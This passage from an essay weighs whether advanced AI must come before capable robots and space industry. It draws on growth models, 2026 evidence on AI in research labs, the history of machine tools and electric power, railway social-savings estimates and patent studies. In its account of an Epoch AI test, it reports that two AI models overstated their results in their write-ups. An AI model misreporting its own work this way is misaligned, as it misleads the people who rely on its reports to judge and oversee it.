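The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the forecast more directly. The blogger, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in the faster simulation. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and therefore expects AI to outdo people by then at any such task that growth requires. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once none of the remaining weak links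 is human labour.

The blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could hardly show the effect of recent AI. But the forecast extends a trend in computer work to manual work, and the trend doesn't show whether robot hardware will allow that. The blogger also expects weak links to remain after 2030, mostly in areas such as energy, and so in effect agrees that another input will set the pace, but disagrees about which one and how soon.

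Some weak links disappear because engineers stop needing the task. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, though people can find new ways of doing each one, as farmers did when they moved from digging by hand to ploughing with an ox and then a tractor. Designers can also remove a task from the list. A booster cast in one piece, for example, would have no joints to seal. If AI is good at finding such designs, a list of today's bottlenecks will overstate how much they will slow it down. Nobody can count the alternative designs in advance, which is a difficulty for both sides.

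### What intelligence cannot hurry

An economic model represents a missing task as a number, which does little to explain why the task is hard to speed up. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things he expects to run short once intelligence is abundant.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide at their own rate, hardware takes time to build, and a scientist often has to finish one experiment before knowing which to do next. The second is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have the same problem. The third is that some systems are too complex to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict their motion only slightly further ahead than present computers can. The fourth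 is the constraints people impose through laws, habits and drug trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both technologies worked. The last is physics, which sets a maximum speed for signals and a minimum energy for computing.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time and only the laws of physics to stay fixed. AI could help physicists build a bigger accelerator, or help biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. An input can thus be the bottleneck for the first few years after powerful AI arrives and matter much less later.

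Amodei applies the list to biology, where he once worked. He guesses that AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He starts by observing that a few new tools and techniques, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

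Amodei does not expect biology to go a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some must follow others. Suppose a cure takes five experiments in a row, each lasting a year. A million AI scientists would still need five years if they could not skip a step. But they could pursue a thousand cures at once if they had enough laboratories. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

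Clinical trials look like a harder limit, since they can last for years. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, a benefit ten times as large, relative to the variation between patients, takes about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Trials of more effective drugs would therefore be shorter, and better simulations or laboratory models could make some rounds of testing unnecessary.

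Amodei's case is weakest in assuming that someone clever enough could make many more discoveries like CRISPR. Discoveries often look obvious afterwards, and nobody knows how many remain. His figure of ten is an informed guess, and he presents it as a guess.

Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. That may be a good reply about biology, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will deliver robots quickly, because engineers would have to develop those robots before using them to speed up experiments.

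### Building things in the real world

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a broader objection in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He argues that economic growth depends on building real objects. A machine might design a better mousetrap, but someone still has to make it. He also argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds growth back, since humanity already has more brainpower than ever before.

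He thinks people in Silicon Valley misjudge this because they made their fortunes from software. Google could become huge quickly because another copy of a program costs almost nothing. A company that makes physical goods also lowers its cost per unit as it grows, but the savings run out sooner. He considers the car maker Tesla remarkable because it scaled up anyway.

Fukuyama describes invention as a designer trying something, watching it fail and changing it, many times over. He claims that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave in the world. Taken literally, this would rule out simulations that can replace physical tests, and it is much stronger than his argument needs. AI can save time without predicting everything, as in the search for a gear alloy. Fukuyama can fairly say that designers will rarely need only one prototype, and that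 each prototype still takes time and money.

Fukuyama's best example is his reply to an engineer at a leading AI company, who had suggested that advanced AI could soon provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama argues that engineers already know what a good water system looks like and that the obstacles are political. Residents do not want to pay more for water, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and in some cities armed gangs make money by reselling water. More intelligence might help a mayor understand these obstacles, but it would not remove the gangs.

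The water example counts against the fourth premise of the argument for AI first, that supplying what is missing is enough for the technology to go ahead. The example applies best to technologies that engineers already understand, where people clearly do not lack knowledge. Nobody yet knows how to build a cheap robot that can do most housework, so it is harder to say what would hold one back.

Fukuyama also argues that growth of 10% a year would soon exhaust land, water and energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for sunlight suggest that energy use, at least, could grow enormously before the supply ran out. Both arguments can be true, because using that sunlight would still require building solar farms. Fukuyama still expects AI to bring huge productivity gains, so he disagrees with the AI-first view mainly about how large and how fast those gains will be.

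### AI in the laboratory in 2026

The AI-first view should hold easily in AI research, because much of the work happens on computers and the companies that do it have the best models. If weak links limit progress even there, they should limit it more for robots and rockets.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was running its coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Staff in its research organisation ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams that held office hours for colleagues with technical problems had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. Udinmwen reported that by November, OpenAI's heaviest users were running up bills of up to $23,000 a day for AI agents.

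These figures measure activity, and research may not speed up as much. OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, which by itself would allow more experiments. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and it names computing power as another limit. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern, although a company with bottlenecks can still move much faster than before.

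Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Amdahl's law shows how AI could write so much code without visibly speeding up progress. If writing code takes a tenth of model development time, doing it instantly makes development only 11% faster.

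In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October account includes more figures, but the laboratory's work may have changed in the weeks since.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether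 models can invent such a method.

Epoch AI's result is evidence against the claim that current AI can replace researchers. It offers little support for the view that experiments set the pace, because the models had money for experiments and still failed to find a good enough idea. Someone who favors putting AI first could even cite the test as a case where the missing input was better thinking. The Google figures are clearer evidence of weak links, because AI produced plenty of code there and progress did not noticeably speed up.

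The most direct test of AI's help with physical work is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. One explanation is that a beginner who has read perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample or misjudge when a step has gone wrong. That would fit the weak-link view, since the novices had plenty of advice but little practical skill.

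The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and its non-significant result does not rule out a modest benefit. It also tested beginners, whereas experienced technicians already have the manual skill and might gain much more from an AI that is good at choosing the next experiment.

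## The case that technologies advance together

Coey's objection to the weak-link model was that companies aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Historians of technology had built a third position on this idea decades before the present debate about AI. They argue that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, which gives people a reason to work on that part next. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether AI, chips or robots come first, because each will be the bottleneck at some point.

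### A faster cutting tool

In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) asked how companies choose which technical problems to work on. He thought the wish to cut costs explains little, because a company gains from a saving wherever it finds one. In practice, engineers work on the tightest constraint in the equipment they already have. Improving one part often makes the next constraint obvious. For example, when car engines became more powerful, engineers saw that they needed better brakes. Rosenberg called this mismatch an imbalance, and a series of them, each leading to the next, a compulsive sequence.

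His most detailed example is the lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Cutting heats the tool, and older tool steels stayed hard only up to about 350°F, which limited heavy cuts in hard metal to 18 to 22 feet per minute. Frederick Taylor and his associates developed an alloy, high-speed steel, that stayed hard up to about 1,100°F. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, they showed it cutting at 80 to 100 feet per minute.

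Factories' old lathes were too weak for the extra strain of the new tools and could not run fast enough for them. Over the next decade, manufacturers made the lathe's bed heavier, its feed mechanism stronger and its drive belts wider. They also replaced the cone pulley, a crude device for changing speed, with lever-operated gears. The new machines were so much faster and more rigid that factories found new uses for them.

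A lathe can cut only as fast as its slowest part allows, and the table shows how that bottleneck moved. Speeds are in feet per minute. The tool speeds are close to the real ones, but the drive and frame speeds are invented.

| Parts replaced | Tool | Drive | Frame | Lathe | Part that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 | tool |
| Tool | 90 | 30 | 40 | 30 | drive |
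| Tool and drive | 90 | 120 | 40 | 40 | frame |
| Tool, drive and frame | 90 | 120 | 150 | 90 | tool |

The new tool is 4.5 times as fast as the old one, but on its own it makes the lathe only 1.5 times as fast. By the last row, the tool is the bottleneck again, because the engineers have improved the drive and frame more than the tool required. Rosenberg observed that inventors often overshoot, since the size of a solution need not match the size of the problem that prompted it. The spare capacity makes an even better tool worth having. Carbide and ceramic tools later set off a very similar sequence.

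In 1899, the steel in cutting tools limited metal cutting, but by 1901 that steel had improved so much that lathes had become the limit.

Bottlenecks attract effort, but some are never fixed. As firearms improved in the sixteenth century, armourers made thicker armour, and by 1588 the duc de Guise owned a suit heavier than 100 pounds. Around 1650, foot soldiers often had no better protection than a leather jerkin.

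### Reverse salients in electric power

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called a lagging part of a system a "reverse salient". Universal Principles of Design's *Reverse Salient* traces the phrase to the military term for a section of an advancing force that has fallen behind and holds up the rest. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors each presented a problem that blocked the next step, and many inventors and businesses then worked independently on these problems.

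Thomas Edison's first electrical system used direct current, which he could not send far at reasonable cost. A wire loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, so the wire loses only a hundredth as much. Transformers made it easy to raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again for customers, but they do not work with direct current. Alternating current was more dangerous, but Millard notes in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that it could travel long distances efficiently over relatively cheap wires.

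Direct current's short range held Edison back, but engineers got past the problem largely by switching to alternating current. Long-distance direct current was therefore not a prerequisite for electrifying a country.

### When the makers and users are strangers

A lathe builder can see when the frame is too weak for the tool. An imbalance between two industries is harder to spot, especially if one of them does not exist yet.

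Rosenberg turned to links between industries in a 1979 essay, *Technological interdependence in the American economy* (1983). He complained that popular writers concentrate on a few great inventions, such as the steam engine and the computer, when the economic benefit of a new technology also depends on other, less obvious ones. He had described an example in earlier work. In the 1890s, bicycle makers found a quick way to shape the outside of a wheel hub, but drilling the inside was still slow. They solved this with an oil-cooled drill that gunsmiths had used for barrels. Many other industries then adopted the drill and benefited from it, although only bicycle makers had needed to solve the original problem.

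Economists call a technology with many uses a general-purpose technology, a concept Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed in the 1990s. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) gives three conditions: the technology is widely used, it can keep improving, and it makes further inventions possible in the industries that use it. Electricity and computers are standard examples. Better computers make it worthwhile to write new software, which in turn makes it worthwhile to improve computers further.

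The trouble is that each side may wait for the other. Bresnahan models this with an inventor who must decide whether to develop something before knowing whether anyone will invent a use for it. In simplified notation:

expected profit = V − r + kS

V is what the invention would earn by itself, r is the cost of developing it, and S is the extra income the inventor would get if a matching invention existed. The inventor estimates the chance of finding such a match as k.

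Suppose a company could develop a new motor for $10 million and earn $6 million from existing customers. It would earn another $10 million if someone made a robot that used the motor. If the company puts the chance of that at 20%, it expects to lose $2 million (6 − 10 + 2), so it doesn't develop the motor. Once a suitable robot is on sale, the company might raise its estimate to 80% and expect a profit of $4 million (6 − 10 + 8). But the robot's designers may be waiting for the motor before they build the robot.

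The wait ends if one side can make a product that pays for itself. Bresnahan points out that each side can learn what the other wants and can do from even a poor first product. AI had this kind of luck with video games, which few people in 1995 would have listed as a prerequisite for advanced AI. Chip companies developed graphics processors to draw the games, and AI researchers later found that the same chips were very good at training neural networks.

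### Three loops in AI progress

AI developers need chips, factories to make them and electricity to run them, and AI could help with all three. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which better AI could lead to still better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves the methods developers use to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

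| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would make progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to change the factories and make a stock of new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | about 80% |

The delays matter a great deal. In three years, a developer could train 12 models one after another, while a company might finish one new factory. The stock of chips could double about three times in that period, judging by Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year.

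The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design is enough, provided that raw materials do not become much harder to get. Doubling the inputs to software research may not double the output, because discoveries get harder to make. The percentages are rough guesses that leave out regulation and war.

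Chip production also involves the most physical work. Robots would have to mine and transport materials, put up buildings and operate the equipment inside. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate this loop last, partly because robotics has progressed relatively slowly. They estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth. Another billion-fold increase would take all the sun's energy, which would require an enormous industry in space.

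One scenario that the three authors find fairly plausible complicates the claim that AI comes before robots and space. In it, software and chip design are not enough to make progress accelerate, so AI far beyond human ability arrives only after robots have greatly expanded industry. Advanced AI might still come before capable robots, but the strongest AI would come after them.

### Chip supply in 2026

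Chips already limit some AI developers much more than others. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. More power stations would therefore do little to help Huawei at present. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, by contrast, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing.

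Chinese developers could get round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

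If Moonshot is right, chips are a bottleneck for it, since the same staff with the same AI tools would release models half as often. Nvidia's chips would still not be a prerequisite, because the releases would continue. But the evidence is thin, since it is a forecast from unnamed sources and a company that releases models less often might improve each one more.

Rosenberg's work suggests that the shortage could also speed up Chinese chip-making. He found that inventors often respond when a war cuts off a familiar supply, because they know exactly what to replace and that people will buy the replacement. When a British blockade stopped Germany importing nitrates from Chile in the First World War, the Germans perfected a way to make them from nitrogen in the air. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported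 in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so the Huawei chips are only a partial substitute so far.

### A prediction that could fail

A theory of moving bottlenecks can seem to fit any history, because whichever technology improves first, a historian can say that it created an imbalance and that the others caught up. Rosenberg himself wrote that historical examples prove nothing on their own. Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* accepts that economic needs focus inventors' attention, but adds that the historical record causes problems for every theory of this kind.

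Unlike the AI-first and weak-link views, this view predicts that demand from the supposedly dependent technology will measurably speed up progress in its supposed prerequisite. For example, AI should improve faster after a boom in robot sales than it would have otherwise, perhaps because robots supply data or income. If robots depend on AI but contribute nothing to its development, the boom should leave the pace of AI progress unchanged.

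To test this, researchers would need to measure how fast the prerequisite was improving before the demand arrived and compare the prerequisite with a similar technology that the demand did not reach. They could apply the test to the Apollo programme's purchases of early microchips, or to launch costs if AI companies start ordering data centres in orbit.

Growth in sales does not by itself show that one technology is advancing another. In an interview in Stanford Magazine's *From Polymers to Power PCs*, Rosenberg said that the paint, glass and synthetic rubber industries grew spectacularly to supply car makers. But in 1969 he had credited the wartime loss of natural rubber from Asia with advancing the research behind America's synthetic rubber industry. Cars created much of the demand for rubber, but the war seems to have made the research urgent. Similarly, Nvidia's yearly doubling of revenue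 shows that AI developers are paying for many more chips, but not that the chips are improving faster than they would have without AI.

Some interdependence between technologies is hard to detect from sales figures. Archibugi and Simonetti (1998) point out in *Objects and Subjects in Technological Interdependence* that companies never sell many of their innovations, so market prices do not show who benefited from them.

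*Dynamics of Reverse Salience as Technological Performance Gap* (Dedehayir and Mäkinen, 2008) measured the gap between personal computer games and the processors that ran them, and found that the games continually lagged behind. This counts against the idea that the bottleneck always shifts from one technology to another. The finding leaves open whether demand from players made the processors improve faster, which is the more important question for AI.

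### Could AI invent what it lacks?

Supporters of the AI-first view can accept Rosenberg's history and reply that AI is an exception. High-speed steel made stronger lathes worth having but could not design them, whereas AI might design its own chips, power stations and factory robots. AI might also reduce the ignorance that Bresnahan describes, since a system with information about both motors and robots could spot a match that two separate companies would miss.

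Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten the delays in their loops, for example by finding quicker ways to build chip factories. How soon this happens depends on how far software can improve before further gains require more chips. They measure progress in effective compute, computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In their rapid scenario, better software raises effective compute at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI speeds up chip-making before software progress noticeably slows. In another scenario, rapid software progress ends after about a thousand-fold gain, and the chip loops start slowly.

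They also give reasons why chip technology may be hard to automate. Chip researchers pass on much of their specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, so those companies have little of it to train their models on. Hardware experiments also have to take place in the physical world. If AI starts to invent what it lacks, one early sign would be that companies need fewer years to build a chip factory.

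## How history can test a claim of dependence

Supporters of all three positions cite earlier inventions, and there are so many that anyone can find one that fits their view. Asking the same questions about every case makes it harder to select only the favorable ones. Five useful tests concern timing, substitutes, sufficiency, direction and foresight.

### Five tests

A historian could test whether electric buses depended on cheap batteries by checking how soon the buses spread after batteries became cheap. A gap of a few years suggests that batteries were the bottleneck. If the gap was thirty years, something else was probably missing too. Even a short gap doesn't prove dependence, since a third change, such as a subsidy for electric transport, might have caused both. Short gaps in most past cases would make it more plausible that capable robots will arrive soon after advanced AI. Gaps of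 decades would suggest a long wait, even if robots do lack intelligence today.

The historian should also look for substitutes. Cities ran electric buses from overhead wires long before good batteries existed, so good batteries were not a prerequisite for electric buses. But these buses could not leave their wires, and the wires cost money, so the historian needs to know how much more the substitute cost and how much worse it was. If past substitutes were usually cheap, engineers may well find a way to build useful robots without advanced AI. If they were usually expensive, it could make sense to develop advanced AI first even if it isn't a prerequisite.

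Batteries pass the sufficiency test if electric buses went ahead once batteries were cheap, with nothing else new, but not if cities also had to build charging stations and wait for their diesel buses to wear out. Whichever part arrives last will look sufficient, because everything else is already in place. A past success of this kind is therefore a good guide to AI only if AI will also be the last part to arrive. If robots still lack cheap motors when advanced AI appears, they will be delayed until those motors are available.

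The direction test, already suggested for a boom in robot sales, checks whether demand for the dependent technology sped up its supposed prerequisite. Bus companies' orders may have paid for the development of better batteries, or battery makers may have developed them for phone companies while bus companies could only wait. If users' orders often paid for the missing technology in the past, selling robots now could bring advanced AI sooner.

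For the foresight test, a historian reads what bus makers wrote before batteries became cheap. If past engineers usually named the right bottleneck, engineers' current opinions about robots and rockets deserve considerable trust. If they were usually wrong, nobody should be confident about whether the missing input is AI, motors or money.

These tests apply to every premise of the argument for AI first except the second, that AI would supply what is missing, because earlier inventions cannot show what a future AI will be able to do.

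### What American railways saved

The substitutes test requires an estimate of what the alternative would have cost. Economic historians have argued longest about US railways, which many of them once considered essential to the country's growth.

In the 1960s the economist Robert Fogel pointed out that wide use does not prove great importance. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains the reasoning. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would have taken over the traffic while saving the country very little. Fogel therefore calculated what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways:

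social saving = (cost per tonne without railways − cost per tonne with them) × tonnes moved

If railways carry a million tonnes at $8 a tonne and boats would have charged $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel began with the transport of farm goods in 1890. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) sets out his calculation. Shipping goods from nine markets in the Midwest to 90 in the East and South by river and canal would have cost at most $73 million more than by rail. To get their goods to market, farmers would have needed wagons to reach the nearest waterway, and wagons were very expensive. Fogel supposed that land more than 40 miles from a waterway might go out of use, so he counted its whole yearly rent, $154 million, as lost. Farmers closer to water would have paid up to $94 million more for transport.

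73 + 154 + 94 = $321 million, or about 2.7% of national income

He then roughly extended the estimate to all freight and got no more than 4.7%. He deliberately made these figures too high by ignoring that people would have shipped less if shipping had cost more. He argued that if even an exaggerated figure was small, railways could not have been indispensable.

The figure was small because Americans already had good waterways. Leunig reports that if wagons had been the only alternative, Fogel's data would have put the saving at over a third of national income. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, are around 20–40%. How hard an invention is to replace can thus depend on where it is used. A robot might need advanced AI in a cluttered kitchen but not in a factory that engineers have arranged around it.

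Fogel also asked what people would have built if they had never had railways. Using detailed maps, he planned 37 more canals, totalling 5,000 miles, and checked the gradients along their routes. Anyone who says that railways were essential is also making a claim about an America without them, and readers could at least inspect Fogel's version. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, traditional historians thought this kind of exercise close to science fiction. Albert Fishlow, the economist who later summarised Gerschenkron's cases, put the saving for 1890 at about double Fogel's figure.

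### Why later estimates are larger

Fogel's 40-mile limit was crude, since a farm 39 miles from a river is hardly better off than one 41 miles away. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) instead used census data to see how land prices changed as the railway network grew. They calculated each county's "market access", which rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other counties, especially populous ones. Railway companies may have built in places that were about to prosper anyway, which would make railways look more valuable than they were. The two economists therefore checked that their result held when they used only changes in access to distant markets.

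Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%. Income from farmland was about 5.35% of national income, so the yearly loss is 0.60 × 5.35%, or about 3.2%. That is only a little above Fogel's figure for farm goods, but their method could never have produced a large one. By this measure, losing every farm in the country would have cost Americans about 5% of their income, though it would plainly have been a catastrophe. Land rent reflects what farmers would pay for a little more land, which is a poor guide to what would happen if there were none.

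Donaldson and Hornbeck disagreed with Fogel more sharply about canals. Fogel thought his extra canals would have avoided 30% of the loss on journeys from farm to market. In their 2013 draft, they found that the canals would have avoided only 13% of the total loss, because railway lines were so dense that the average farmer hauled goods only about ten miles to reach one. Better country roads would have avoided about 20%. Most of the benefit from better roads would have been available even with railways, which suggests that railways had done little to discourage road improvements.

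*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) added manufacturing and reached much larger figures. American manufacturers were spending about $80 on materials, labour and capital for every $100 of goods they sold. If cheap transport let a factory sell another $1,000 of goods, the goods were worth about $200 more than the inputs, on top of any saving in freight. Fogel had left this gain out by assuming that extra output is worth only what it costs to make. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the gap existed partly because firms charged more than their costs and partly because they struggled to borrow enough to expand.

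| Estimate for 1890 | Yearly loss without railways, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Fogel, farm goods | 2.7% |
| Fogel, all freight | 4.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, farmland | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same US population | 5.5%, or 8.2% with Fogel's 2.7% added |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller US population | 26.7% |

The last figure is so much larger because fewer people would have lived in a poorer America. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated that the population would have had to fall by 66% for the remaining workers to be as well off as they really were. They expect the truth to lie between their two cases. If the country had lacked only its immigrants and their children, the loss would have been 14%. The larger figures also measure a loss to the United States, not to the world, since people who stayed in Europe would have worked there.

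None of these estimates implies that railways were a prerequisite for American prosperity, but they differ tenfold on how much the economy would have lost without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg equate their largest figure to roughly 12 years of growth in manufacturing productivity. By the same measure, Fogel's 2.7% equals little more than one year of growth.

The dispute suggests that valuing AI by the cost of replacing it, while everything else stays the same, can be misleading. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 2% for unlimited software has this weakness. Measuring too early causes a similar problem. Leunig cites an estimate that steam engines were worth only about 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, when few factories had one.

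Hornbeck and Rotemberg also found that more expensive railways would have been a far better substitute than canals. If railways had charged twice as much, the loss would have been 8.7%, compared with 23.5% if Fogel's canals had replaced them. The closest substitute for advanced AI may likewise be a weaker AI that costs more to use.

### Evidence from millions of patents

Railways are a single case, but patents let economists study hundreds of fields at once, because each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on.

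In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) studied 1.8 million US patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to work out how much, and how quickly, each field drew on every other field. They then used new patents in those source fields to predict how many patents each field would produce from 1995 to 2004. For example, chemical coatings had produced patents at a similar rate to nuclear and X-ray technology in 1975–1984. The main source field for coatings then grew much faster than the one for X-rays, and after 1995 coatings patents grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray patents.

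The predictions explained 55% of the variation in patenting between fields, partly because large fields tend to stay large. A stricter test was whether a field produced more patents than usual when its sources had recently done well. On this test, the predictions explained 14%, which is modest but not negligible. The results also depended on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data, so they may partly reflect the computer boom.

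The three economists also ran a version of the direction test and found that progress in the fields a technology draws on predicted its patents better than progress in the fields that use it. This is some evidence against the view that demand from users drives technological progress. But patents are a poor measure of demand, because customers can want a better product without patenting anything.

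Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied growth rates, which are harder to predict than totals. They used US patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields, fitted their model to the years up to 2002, and forecast the next fifteen. The average error, as a percentage of the true number of patents, was 20 percentage points smaller when forecasts included a field's source fields than when they used only the field's own past. It was 28 points smaller when the forecasts also used those source fields' actual growth rates over the forecast period.

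A field seems to benefit fairly soon from progress in related fields. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) found that an unexpected burst of invention in closely related fields raised a field's own patenting within about five years, and that the effect then faded. This figure is useful for the timing test, but it measures only the wait for a patent, and building a factory or finding a customer may take much longer.

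These studies make it likely that progress in AI will speed up fields that draw heavily on it. They do not show that any field needs AI, since fields still produced inventions when the fields they drew on advanced slowly. The studies also concern ordinary progress. Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether large leaps follow the same pattern, and Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields, which excludes the emergence of a new technology.

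Patents can also help test sufficiency. In some machines, such as Rosenberg's lathes, improving one part causes problems in others. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, looked for this problem in 27 technologies by counting words such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome" in their most-cited patents. Yearly improvement ranged from 3% to 65%, and technologies whose patents used these words more tended to improve more slowly. The correlation was 0.56, so the word count explains about 31% of the variation.

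Aircraft had the highest count. Basnet and Magee cite the explanation that machines that handle a lot of power have side effects, such as heat and vibration, which chips handling information at low power largely avoid. This may also apply to robots and rockets. Better software alone might therefore be less likely to be enough for a walking robot than for a program that writes text.

### Simultaneous and late inventions

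Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both invented the jet engine in the 1930s. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in science and technology, and in 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton found 261. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton also pointed out that people had been independently noticing this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

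When two people make the same invention in the same decade, the recent arrival of knowledge or materials they both lacked explains this better than individual genius does. On this view, inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, and a clever inventor is easy to replace. But a shared need could produce the same coincidence. For example, two engineers might both design a jet engine because air forces suddenly wanted faster planes.

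A list of inventions that several people made independently also cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to count both. Academics surveyed in 1966 had roughly a 2.5% chance of losing a given project to a rival who published first. About 2.9% of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

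Clancy then asked how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). The calculation treats all ideas alike, and Clancy thinks rediscovery is relatively common when people can see that an idea will be big. Still, important work can go unrepeated for a long time. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody Diaconis had asked in America could help, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

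Some inventions appear long after everything needed to make them is available. The physicist Charles Townes combined existing science and equipment to make the maser, a microwave amplifier that was a forerunner of the laser. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, says in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily that the ingredients had been available for decades. He suspects that such delays are common.

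Inventions that appeared long after all their parts were available are good evidence for the AI-first view. The missing input was the idea of combining those parts, and a machine that thinks well might find many more such combinations. These late inventions are also evidence against the claim that technologies appear as soon as their prerequisites exist.

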